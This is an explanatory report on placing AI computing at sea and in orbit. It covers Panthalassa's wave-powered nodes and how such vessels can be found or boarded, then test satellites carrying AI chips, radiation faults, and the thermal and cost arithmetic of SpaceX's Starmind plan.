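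If something breaks, the operator can recall the node to port. The trip takes a week or two, and a crew then swaps the whole computing unit. Sheldon-Coulson expects the servers to be available about 1 percent less of the time than on land. This arrangement depends on a safe port and a control system that only the operator can command. An intruder who took over that system might bring the whole fleet to one place.

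Sound should be only a minor threat to the nodes because, the company says, they use solid-state electronics (Rogelberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*).

### What Panthalassa had put to sea by the end of 2026

Panthalassa launched prototypes in 2021 and 2024 that generated power, steered themselves and ran computers at sea for weeks at a time. It planned to launch the first Ocean-3 in October 2026. As of December 4, the vessel had only reached its last stop before going to sea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. So no Ocean-3 was doing AI work at sea by then, although some articles describe the nodes as already deployed.

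Reports also differ on the size of the Ocean-3. The Jerusalem Post gives its length as 170 feet (52 meters), while Rogelberg describes structures of nearly 280 feet (85 meters). The longer figure fits the range Sheldon-Coulson gave for the company's designs, but it may not apply to this vessel.

Panthalassa has raised money faster than it has built hardware. The investor Peter Thiel led a $140 million round in May 2026 that valued the company at close to $1 billion. On December 3, the company announced another $250 million at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, according to Turoczy (2026), in *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*. A month earlier, it had opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, where it wants to replace one-off construction with an assembly line, according to OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026).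 OPB put the year's fundraising at more than $300 million when the factory opened, so some of the $250 million announced in December may have been raised earlier.

Other projects are at a similar or earlier stage. Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, ran a wave generator at sea for 13 months and got about 10 kilowatts from it. It now wants to build 500-kilowatt nodes powered by waves and sunlight, and clusters of up to 100 megawatts. Aikido Technologies planned to have a 100-kilowatt data center on a floating wind platform off Norway by the end of 2026, and one of 15 to 18 megawatts off Britain in 2028.

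### How an attacker finds a vessel at sea

Cameron McNatt, Mocean's chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal that the company's low floats would be "basically invisible" from land. That should please coastal residents, but it doesn't mean the floats would be hidden from a navy or an intelligence agency, which wouldn't search from the shore.

The easiest way to find a ship is to pick up its Automatic Identification System (AIS) signal. International rules require ships of 300 tons or more on international voyages to carry an AIS transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds. Other ships use the signals to avoid collisions. Satellites pick them up too, and anyone can look up most large ships on a website. A crew can switch the transponder off or send a false position, as smugglers and sanctioned oil tankers do, but a sudden loss of signal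 can attract attention.

Radar satellites can find ships that don't transmit their position. They send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through clouds. A steel hull shows up as a bright spot against the sea. Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps activity at sea, compared radar images with transponder records and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking.

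Sailing away after a satellite has passed gives a ship only limited protection. At 15 knots, it could be anywhere within 670 kilometers a day later, an area of 1.4 million square kilometers. But a radar satellite that images a strip 250 kilometers wide can cover that area in about 14 minutes of imaging, spread over several orbits. The attacker would then have to pick out the right ship, which is much harder in a busy shipping lane than in empty ocean, so a busy lane might be the best place to hide a data center built into an ordinary cargo ship.

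A Panthalassa node is a much smaller radar target than a cargo ship. A metal sphere 10 meters across has a radar cross-section of about 80 square meters, while a cargo ship's can reach thousands. In wide, coarse radar images, echoes from four-meter waves would help mask the node. Sharper images would probably show it, but they cover less ocean, so an attacker would need a rough idea of where to look. The company plans to keep each node within a designated area, which would narrow the search.

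A data center's heat is harder to detect at sea than on land. A stationary 100-megawatt ship would leave a patch of warm water, and a thermal camera could detect the part that reached the surface. If the ship moved at 10 knots and its wake mixed the heat through a channel 30 meters wide and 10 meters deep, the water would warm by less than 0.02°C. The funnel would be easier for the camera to detect, because about half the fuel's energy leaves the engines as heat, much of it in the exhaust. A 400-kilowatt node has no funnel and warms only about 20 liters of water a second by 5°C.

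The node's radio link may do more to reveal its location. A satellite antenna sends a narrow beam upward, which is hard to intercept from a ship on the horizon but easier to detect from an aircraft or another satellite overhead. Starlink also needs each terminal's approximate location to serve it. An intruder with access to those records, or to the fleet's own control software, could find the node without searching the ocean.

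Safety rules also make floating nodes harder to hide. A ship could sink if it hit an unlit steel structure, so an operator in peacetime has good reason to fit its nodes with lights and transponders and to tell maritime authorities where they are. The operator could switch off the lights and transponders in a war, but an enemy would already have months of records of the nodes' positions.

### Why missile submarines can stay hidden

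A fleet of self-powered nodes scattered across the oceans resembles a fleet of missile submarines. Nuclear powers rely on such submarines to survive a surprise attack because an enemy can't destroy all of them at once if it doesn't know where they are. The nodes are also distant and dispersed, but they lack the concealment that submarines get from staying deep and quiet and transmitting almost nothing.

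Very low frequency radio signals, at 3 to 30 kilohertz, are among the few that penetrate seawater. They reach the top few tens of meters, so navies use them to send orders to submerged submarines, which receive them through a long trailing wire or a buoy near the surface. The channel is extremely slow. At 200 bits a second, a 1,000-word message takes four minutes. It also works in only one direction, because transmitting needs a huge antenna on land and often a megawatt or more of power. Missile submarines on patrol mostly receive rather than transmit, because replying at any useful speed requires an antenna at or above the surface, where radar might spot it and receivers might locate the signal.

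A missile submarine can stay submerged and rely on a receive-only, low-frequency radio channel because it needs only one short order, but an inference service has to send answers continuously. A model writing 100 words a second for a single user produces about 4,800 bits a second, which is 24 times what the channel carries, and the channel can't send data from the vessel at all. A Panthalassa node also couldn't dive to hide, since it gets its power from waves at the surface.

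A submerged computer would be better suited to long jobs with short results. It could work on a research problem or a large software project for a week, then raise an antenna for five minutes and send 375 megabytes at 10 megabits a second, enough for more than 60 million words of plain text. A submarine reactor could power many such computers while the boat moved slowly, although pumps and cooling equipment would have to be quiet. No navy has announced such a plan, and it would be very expensive. A new American missile submarine costs around $10 billion, so even if it could carry 20 megawatts of computing, each megawatt would cost about $500 million before the chips, compared with $38 million for a complete data center on land.

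### Boarding, escorts and the law of the sea

A vessel moored in port is under the authority of the port's country. In the United States, floating data centers that are tied to the shore and carry no passengers are exempt from Coast Guard inspection, according to MarineLink, though most owners seek voluntary certification to satisfy insurers and lenders. Port security also protects these vessels. At Stockton, the Coast Guard, the Department of Homeland Security and the county sheriff patrol the land and the river around the barge.

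A node hundreds of miles out has no such protection, and its legal position is less clear. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is generally subject only to the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. A foreign warship may board a merchant ship without the flag state's consent in only a few cases, such as when the ship is suspected of piracy or has no nationality. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of its rules on navigation as binding custom.

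An operator would want to register its nodes, because any navy could board an unregistered one. Each country sets its own conditions for registration, and lawyers disagree about whether every unmanned floating structure counts as a ship. A small state that sells its flag cheaply has no navy to send to a node's aid in the Southern Ocean, while a US flag would bring stronger backing but might make the node a target for America's enemies. In a war between states, the law of naval warfare allows each side to capture the other's merchant ships outside neutral waters, so the flag of a country at war would not stop its enemy from boarding the node.

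Governments have taken unmanned craft in peacetime. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized a US Navy underwater glider off the Philippines, near the American ship that was about to recover it, and China returned it five days later. In August 2022, an Iranian ship began towing a small American surface drone in the Gulf and let it go after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Two days later, an Iranian frigate picked up two more in the Red Sea. Iran returned them the next morning, but the US Navy said their cameras were missing.

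Seizing an AI node would be more rewarding. At Epoch AI's cost ratio, the servers and network equipment in a 400-kilowatt node would be worth about $10 million. The node's memory would also hold the weights of whatever model it was running, which might be worth far more. An operator can encrypt the weights and program the computers to erase the keys if somebody opens the compartment, but a skilled team with weeks to work on the hardware might get around this. A node running an open-weight model would hold no secret weights.

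Guarding the nodes would be difficult. A warship traveling at 30 knots needs more than 14 hours to cover 800 kilometers, long enough for a boarding party to cut a node open or tow it away. Permanent escorts would cost much more than the nodes and be far easier to spot on radar. Patrolling a tight cluster of nodes would cost less, but an attacker would have only one area to search and could hit many nodes there.

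## Test satellites that carry AI chips

Drones and boarding parties cannot reach a satellite in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground, and sunlight powers its computers without fuel deliveries. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data center satellites. The leading demonstrations in orbit so far are far smaller, with one satellite from the American startup Starcloud, one from Google and a group of 12 from China.

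### Starcloud-1

Starcloud, which Nvidia backs, launched its first satellite on November 2, 2025. Starcloud-1 weighed about 60 kilograms and carried one H100 chip. About a month later the chip ran Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. In December the company used the chip to train nanoGPT, a small language model, on the works of Shakespeare, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026).

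Starcloud probably did very little training. NanoGPT is a program for teaching people how language models work. Its standard Shakespeare example trains a model with about 10 million weights in around three minutes on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. If Starcloud trained a model of that size, a model with a trillion weights would be about 100,000 times larger. The H100 also worked alone, so the run did not test the fast links between chips that large training runs depend on.

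It is unclear how long the chip kept working. Starcloud expected the satellite to last about 11 months, and the best-known results come from the first two months. The company planned to launch Starcloud-2, with more chips and a much larger radiator, in late 2026. It is also unclear whether that satellite has flown. Reports on Google's satellite in October still mentioned only Starcloud-1.

### Google's Suncatcher prototype

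Suncatcher is Google's research project on computing in space. Its first satellite, built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, launched on October 1, 2026, on a SpaceX flight shared with other customers, according to *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for its own data centers.

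The chips first had to survive the launch. A rocket's acceleration can reach 10 g (10 times the force of gravity), and single components can experience 50 to 100 g (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Before the flight, engineers shook the satellite along all three axes and tested it in a vacuum chamber that simulates the temperatures of space.

After launch, the team spent about three weeks switching on and checking the satellite's systems. In the last week of October, engineers sent a prompt asking for a haiku as the satellite passed over a ground station. Gemma 4, which Google had loaded before launch, wrote the poem, and the satellite transmitted it while flying over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Google called this the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher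 prototype satellite*). Engineers then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's own systems.

The haiku shows that the computer, the chip and the radio link all work. But a satellite in low orbit is within range of a ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. Unless other satellites relay the signal, a user has to wait for the satellite to pass overhead to send a question, and perhaps wait for another pass to get the answer.

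Google wants its Suncatcher satellite to work for a year. The next tests will cover heat and radiation (Stanciuc, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, 2026). If the chips hold up, Google will launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them. In November 2026 it ordered a launch on New Glenn, Blue Origin's heavy rocket (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026). Later satellites would each carry dozens of TPUs, and one published design has 81 satellites flying in close formation. Travis Beals, who leads the project, does not expect computing in space to become cheaper than on the ground within five years (NPR, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026).

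### Why the chips run for minutes at a time

In space, heat pipes carry heat from a chip to a radiator, a panel that gives it off as infrared light. Radiation is the only way to get rid of the heat, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. Each heat pipe is a sealed tube containing a little liquid, which evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end before a wick draws it back. The pipe has no pump that could break, which matters where nobody can repair it.

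Google's radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite, Beals told NPR, and weight makes a launch more expensive. A small radiator sheds heat more slowly than a working chip produces it, and the surplus warms up the chip and the metal around it until the operator has to stop. The running time is roughly

**time = heat the hardware can store per degree × allowed temperature rise ÷ surplus heat per second**

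If the chip warms 10 kilograms of aluminum, which stores 900 joules per kilogram for each degree, and the temperature may rise by 40°C, the metal can absorb 360,000 joules. That takes 20 minutes with a surplus of 300 watts and 15 minutes with 400 watts. These inputs are illustrative, but the results match the reported limits. Before the launch, Google expected runs of 15 minutes, and later reports give about 20 minutes.

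Power is also a limit. The satellite generates up to one kilowatt for the TPUs and its other systems, so only one of the four TPUs can work at a time. Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch, attributes the 20-minute limit to power, while NPR attributed the earlier 15-minute limit to heat. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *太空里也能跑AI？* (2026), gives both reasons, and both are plausible. The satellite's orbit keeps its panels in almost constant sunlight, so it doesn't need heavy batteries, but a Google employee wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy. That suggests a working chip uses more power than the panels can spare.

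An orbit at this height takes about 95 minutes. If the satellite completed one 20-minute run per orbit, it would be computing 21 percent of the time. Larger panels and radiators would remove the limit but add weight.

### China's Three-Body Computing Constellation

In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites for the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the Hangzhou research institute Zhejiang Lab and the satellite maker ADA Space. The partners plan to expand it to about 2,800 satellites.

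The developers said that each satellite could perform up to 744 trillion operations a second and that the 12 together could perform five quadrillion. Twelve times 744 trillion is almost nine quadrillion, so perhaps some of the satellites have weaker processors. Makers of small AI processors usually count operations on 8-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about two quadrillion of those a second. On that basis, the group has the computing power of between two and five H100s.

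The Chinese satellite group's main task is to analyze data in orbit. An ordinary imaging satellite sends its pictures to the ground for a computer to search, but the radio link is often too slow to carry everything the camera records. The Chinese satellites process images on board using a model with eight billion weights, so they can send down short results instead. The group also has an instrument for detecting gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes from distant cosmic explosions.

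These satellites resemble the US Army's computing vehicles more than a data center, because they put a modest computer next to the sensor that supplies its data. After an attack on data centers on the ground, they could keep finding ships or vehicles in their own images, but this would be useful only if they could still send the results to someone.

The developers say lasers connect the satellites at up to 100 gigabits a second. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a 2025 study by Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, gives the same figure as the maximum for commercial laser links between satellites. The researchers estimate that satellites working together like the chips in a data center would need about 10 terabits a second on each link, 100 times as much. In a laboratory, they have sent 800 gigabits a second each way over a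 short distance. The pair of satellites planned for 2027 should show how well such links work in orbit.

### How radiation harms chips

Protons and heavier particles from the sun and the rest of the galaxy constantly pass through satellites. They harm chips in two ways.

The first kind of damage builds up slowly, as passing particles leave electric charge in the thin insulating layers inside a chip. The charge makes transistors switch less reliably or leak current, and eventually the chip fails. Engineers measure the total radiation dose in rads, a unit of absorbed energy.

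A single particle can also cause an immediate fault. It leaves a trail of charge that may crash the computer or flip a bit, for example by turning a stored 0 into a 1. The chip usually works normally afterward. Many memory chips store extra bits that let them detect and correct a flipped bit, but a flip in the circuits that do calculations can produce a wrong number without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

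### Google's proton-beam test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested how much radiation a TPU can take by putting one of Google's Trillium TPUs and its host computer in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The eight-centimeter-wide beam covered the whole chip, including its memory. The chip ran memory tests, calculations and a language-model workload while the protons hit it.

The team expects a chip in Suncatcher's type of orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. At its highest setting, the beam delivered 750 rads in 45 seconds. The memory first behaved irregularly after 2,000 rads, almost three times the five-year dose. One chip received 15,000 rads, 20 times the five-year dose, and the accumulated radiation caused no permanent failure. Cumulative radiation damage therefore looks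 manageable for a five-year mission, though the test covered very few chips.

Single-particle faults were much more common. The table converts the doses at which they occurred into rates for one chip in orbit that receives 150 rads a year.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | In orbit, about one every |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in a calculation | 14 to 20 rads | six weeks |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rads | three and a half months |
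| Crash of the host computer | about 210 rads | 17 months |
| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rads | 33 years |

Inference can tolerate these rates. The team estimates that if a chip answered one request per second, a silent error would affect about one answer in three million.

Faults are a bigger problem in training, because a wrong number from one chip can end up in the weights on all the others, and a fault that stops one chip can stop the whole run. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, had about eight unexpected interruptions a day. The same number of TPUs in orbit would have about 150 uncorrectable memory errors a day, nearly 20 times as many, and a silent error every four minutes. Software could catch some of these errors and restart the work from a saved copy, but frequent restarts would waste a lot of computing. The team says the effect on training needs more study.

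If the chips on the satellite now in orbit behave like the one in the beam test and run 21 percent of the time, they should produce only about two silent errors a year, or more if their shielding is thinner than the study assumed. A year in orbit can show whether the chips survive, but so few errors would give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The beam test also does not cover the far higher doses that could follow a nuclear explosion in space.

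Chips also fail for reasons other than radiation, and nobody can replace them in orbit as technicians do in a data center. Google's researchers therefore suggest building spares into each satellite. Microsoft's sealed vessel off Orkney did well for two years without repairs, but its servers stayed at steady temperatures and didn't go through a rocket launch. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that being in orbit makes maintenance 10 or perhaps 100 times as costly and complex.

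### Less power than one rack on the ground

The power these satellites have used for AI can be estimated from their chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The Chinese processors probably use about as much energy per operation as Nvidia's Orin, a small AI computer for robots and vehicles that performs 275 trillion operations a second on 60 watts.

| Satellites | AI hardware running at once | Likely computing power |
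|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | one H100 | up to 0.7 kW |
| Suncatcher prototype | one TPU | less than 1 kW |
| Three-Body, 12 satellites | 12 sets of small processors | 1 to 2 kW in total |

The total is less than four kilowatts, about 3 percent of what one 72-chip rack draws on the ground. Some other satellites also carry small AI processors, so the true total is somewhat higher. But the satellites in the table may never have all run at once, because Starcloud-1 was near the end of its planned life when Google's prototype launched.

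Four kilowatts is about what the computers in one of the Army's Stryker hubs use. In a data center, it would support two or three H100s.

Matching a one-megawatt container would take more than 1,000 satellites like Google's prototype, even if their chips could run all the time. With one 20-minute run per orbit, it would take nearly 5,000.

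## SpaceX's Starmind plan and the physics of computing in orbit

The leading satellites carrying AI chips so far have run less than four kilowatts of computing combined. SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would supply 150 kilowatts, so seven of them would match a one-megawatt container. SpaceX wants to launch up to a million such satellites in a constellation called Starmind. It presents the plan as a source of cheap computing and does not cite protection from attack as a reason for it. Before Starmind could serve as survivable compute, SpaceX would have to show that it can keep satellites this powerful cool and launch enough of them.

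### What the FCC approved

In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites and their use of radio, for approval of a constellation of orbital data centers. SpaceX described the constellation as a step toward a civilization that can "harness the Sun's full power", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the application on November 25. Its order covers up to 1,000,000 satellites in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, according to Canales's *Starmind* (2026). The FCC rejected petitions against the plan from Amazon's satellite business, the American Astronomical Society and the satellite operator Viasat, Canales's former employer.

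Press accounts of the deadlines differ. Citing the order, Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists one satellite by November 25, 2033, half the constellation by November 2038 and all of it by November 2040. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* adds a deadline of 10 percent by 2035, leaves out the one in 2040, and reports that the FCC did not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all million. The two lists fit together:

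| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Computing power at 150 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 0.15 MW |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 15 GW |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 75 GW |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 150 GW |

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, has applied the same intervals to large constellations since 2019. Under its rules, an operator that misses a milestone keeps the right to a smaller constellation. If the FCC treats its deadlines the same way, SpaceX could stop well short of a million satellites.

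The first deadline requires SpaceX to launch only one satellite within seven years. Canales notes that SpaceX did not have to post a bond, which is money an operator forfeits if it fails to build what it promised. The FCC also said that it was not its role to decide whether orbital data centers are commercially viable.

A condition on debris may matter more. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometers. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its reply to objectors, had described four groups of satellites at 686 to 1,002 kilometers, according to the FCC's later questions to the company. SpaceX therefore needs further approval for nearly all of its proposed layout. Air drag usually brings down a dead satellite from 500 kilometers within a few years, but one at 1,000 kilometers can stay up for centuries.

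SpaceX has good reason to want the higher orbits, which get more sunlight. A satellite can follow the line between day and night so that the Sun nearly always shines on its panels. At 600 kilometers, such a satellite still passes through the Earth's shadow for up to 20 minutes per orbit during about three months of the year. At 1,000 kilometers, it spends at most about 13 minutes per orbit in shadow, during about two months of the year. SpaceX also asked for orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, where a satellite can spend about a third of each orbit in the dark and has to carry batteries or stop computing.

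The FCC declined to carry out an environmental review. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space policy, and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about collisions, interference with telescopes and the atmospheric effects of satellites burning up, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Other companies also plan orbital data centers, including 88,000 from Starcloud and 51,000 from Blue Origin, according to *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026).

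### One rack with wings

The satellites span 70 to 75 meters, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Solar panels make up most of that width. The AI1 design has a 70-meter span, 150 kilowatts for computing and a 110-square-meter radiator.

At Abilene and Colossus 2, each 72-chip rack uses about 150 kilowatts, including its share of the networking. One AI1 satellite is therefore roughly equivalent to one rack. A gigawatt would take about 6,700 satellites, and matching Colossus 2 would take 8,300. The full million satellites would have almost ten times the combined IT power of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks.

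Estimates of the solar panel area an AI1 needs vary widely. Van Berkel (2026), a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, assumes in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that panels in orbit yield about 400 watts per square meter, so an AI1 would need 375 square meters. Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows 5,640 square meters per megawatt of computing in *Orbital Data Centers*, or about 850 for an AI1. Turyshev's estimate is larger because the panels lose power as they age and must also charge batteries and run the rest of the spacecraft.

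### How hot the radiator has to be

A radiator in a vacuum gives off heat at a rate set by the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

**heat = emissivity × σ × emitting area × temperature⁴**

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. Temperature is in kelvins, which count from absolute zero.

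If the AI1's panel radiates from both faces, 110 square meters of panel gives 220 square meters of emitting area. To shed 150 kilowatts, the temperature has to be

**(150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220))^¼ ≈ 340 K, or 67°C**

If the 110 square meters included both faces, the radiator would need to be at about 404 K (131°C), which is too hot for the chips. The published figure therefore makes sense only as the area of one face of a panel that radiates from both.

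Because the temperature enters to the fourth power, a radiator that runs 10 percent hotter sheds 46 percent more heat. A small change in what the chips can tolerate makes a big difference to the size of the panel:

| Radiator temperature | Two-sided panel needed for 150 kW |
|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 181 m² |
| 318 K (45°C) | 144 m² |
| 340 K (67°C) | 110 m² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 78 m² |

Nvidia designs its newest racks to take in coolant at up to about 45°C. The coolant in an AI1 would leave the radiator at about 60°C, so the chips would run hotter than they do on the ground, which usually shortens their lifespan. Van Berkel reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said AI chips are designed to work at 370 K (about 97°C). That is close to the chip's limit, and the radiator has to be cooler than the chip to draw heat from it.

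The calculation leaves out heat from outside the satellite. A panel with one edge pointed at Earth would absorb about 11 kilowatts of infrared radiation from the planet and run about 6°C hotter. Full sunlight on one white face would add around 30 kilowatts and 16°C, so the satellite has to keep its radiator edge-on to the Sun. Its lasers and power converters also give off heat. These heat sources don't rule out the design, but they leave SpaceX little margin if it wants to keep the panel at 110 square meters.

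Van Berkel thinks a satellite could plausibly shed 100 kilowatts without pumps, but his estimate doesn't account for moving the heat from the chips to the far end of the panel. Google's prototype does this with heat pipes, but it runs less than a kilowatt of computing. An AI1 would probably need a pumped loop. If the coolant was similar to water and warmed by 10°C as it passed the chips, the pumps would have to move 3.6 liters a second for the satellite's whole life, with nobody to repair them.

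### Why SpaceX and Google want to compute in orbit

Musk calculates that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity annually "with no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". He has also estimated that space will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. A company that builds in orbit doesn't have to buy land, wait for a grid connection or win over neighbors. Turyshev agrees that the main constraint on the ground is often how fast a site can get power, not how much energy exists in total.

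Google's researchers on Project Suncatcher are more cautious. They say a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground, because it loses no sunlight to night, clouds or air. They expect that launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, they estimate, the cost of launching a satellite, spread over its life, would be about the same per year as the electricity cost of a data center on the ground.

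Van Berkel's figures support their estimate. These list Starlink's V3 satellite, SpaceX's largest communications model, at 2,000 kilograms with 100 kilowatts of solar power, or 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 a kilogram, launching one kilowatt costs $4,000, or $800 a year over a five-year life. Van Berkel puts the electricity for a gigawatt data center at $0.6 billion a year, or $600 per kilowatt, which is close to the launch cost. But the comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and electricity is only a small part of an AI data center's cost.

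### How much depends on ten kilograms per kilowatt

Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton means 10 kilograms of satellite for each kilowatt of computing. At that ratio, an AI1 would weigh 1.5 tonnes. A 72-chip rack on the ground weighs about 1.4 tonnes by itself, so SpaceX would have to leave out the steel cabinet and much of the power equipment, then fit the solar panels, radiator, lasers and thrusters into the weight saved.

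Turyshev's estimate is much higher, at 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt for solar panels, batteries and radiators alone, and 34 to 59 for the whole spacecraft. The whole-spacecraft range would give an AI1 a mass of 5.1 to 8.9 tonnes.

Part of the gap comes from the radiator. Turyshev assumes 2,500 square meters of radiator per megawatt, while the AI1 would have about 730 because it runs hot and radiates from both faces. At an illustrative five kilograms per square meter, the smaller radiator would save about nine kilograms per kilowatt, reducing the low end of Turyshev's range to about 25. By van Berkel's figures, SpaceX has already cut satellite mass from 30 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power in its first Starlink satellites to 20 in the V3. Reaching 10 would mean halving the V3's figure while adding a rack of AI chips.

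Mass matters so much because it multiplies the cost of both launching and building. Turyshev starts from what a company would pay for infrastructure on the ground, $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital system can match that only if launch and construction together cost no more than

**$10,000 to $40,000 ÷ 40 kg = $250 to $1,000 per kilogram**

The public price of a dedicated launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 is about $3,400 a kilogram, which is 3.4 to 13.5 times that allowance and excludes the cost of building the satellite. At Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the allowance would be four times as large, at $1,000 to $4,000 a kilogram, and even the Falcon 9 price would fall within the range, near the top.

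The lower part of Turyshev's range is probably the fairer test. An operator has to buy the chips wherever it puts them, so orbit can save only the cost of everything else. That cost is $12,000 per kilowatt by Epoch AI's figures, which allows $300 a kilogram at Turyshev's mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt and $1,200 at Musk's. Free sunlight would also save $600 a year in electricity, or $3,000 per kilowatt over five years, but this would raise the allowance at Turyshev's mass by only $75 a kilogram.

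The next table assumes that launch costs $200 a kilogram and that building the satellite, without its AI chips, costs $1,000 a kilogram. Outside estimates of the building cost are roughly the same for Starlink satellites, and SpaceX makes more satellites than anyone else. Chips and networking add $26 billion per gigawatt, as on the ground. The number of launches is based on van Berkel's assumption that Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, can carry 200 tonnes.

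| Mass per kW | Mass per GW | Starship launches per GW | Launch only | Launch, satellites and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | 10,000 tonnes | 50 | $2 billion | $38 billion |
| 20 kg (Starlink V3, without AI chips) | 20,000 tonnes | 100 | $4 billion | $50 billion |
| 34 kg (Turyshev, low) | 34,000 tonnes | 170 | $6.8 billion | $67 billion |
| 59 kg (Turyshev, high) | 59,000 tonnes | 295 | $11.8 billion | $97 billion |

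Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity on the ground costs $38 billion. Using Musk's mass figure, a gigawatt in orbit would cost the same to build and would avoid the cost of electricity. Using Turyshev's, it would cost 1.8 to 2.6 times as much. Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found a similar range, from about 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground.

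Even these totals make orbit look better than it is, because a satellite in low orbit lasts only about five years. On the ground, an owner can put new chips into the same building and keep its substation and cooling plant for 15 years or more. An orbital operator has to replace the solar panels and radiators along with the chips. Building longer-lasting satellites would avoid this, but would leave the operator with old chips that nobody can swap.

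### Running a model on one satellite

Van Berkel thinks inference in orbit is feasible if each satellite answers requests by itself. A trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte, and the 72 chips in a current rack have around 20 terabytes of fast memory, so an AI1 with similar hardware could hold the whole model and the working data for many conversations. Van Berkel estimates that a model of this size needs a handful of racks today, and he expects more efficient chips to reduce that to one satellite. He assumes several copies of the model and fast replies for interactive users, so a service with slower replies could run on less hardware.

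Turyshev measures the load on the links by communication intensity, which is the data passed between orbit and ground divided by the energy the computers use. Written answers need very little data per joule. An AI1 writing 100 words a second for each of 5,000 people would send 24 megabits a second, or 160 bits per joule. Analyzing video sent up from the ground would need far more.

Turyshev is nevertheless skeptical about orbital computing for ordinary users on Earth. He thinks it can compete only if the work needs little communication, the satellites stay busy and last a long time, and launch and construction become very cheap. He finds two other uses more credible in the near term: processing data from sensors already in space, as China's Three-Body satellites do, and adding computers to communication satellites.

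For survivable compute, the satellites' independence matters more than their cost. Losing one AI1 from a one-gigawatt fleet would remove 0.015 percent of its capacity, and no satellite needs a grid, a fuel truck or a technician. But an enemy might disable many of them at once, as with Amazon's zones in the Gulf.

### Why training needs the satellites to fly close together

Satellites training a large model together would have to exchange data constantly by laser. Google's researchers have worked out a formation for this, a flat cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometer, at an average altitude of 650 kilometers, with neighbors about 100 to 200 meters apart.

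Google wants the satellites close together because a laser beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance, a receiver of the same size catches a quarter of the light, and the link can carry correspondingly less data. Over a few hundred meters, the researchers think a link could reach the 10 terabits a second that such a cluster needs by using many parallel beams and colors of light. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, so the cluster changes shape as it circles the Earth, but small thrusters should be enough to hold it together.

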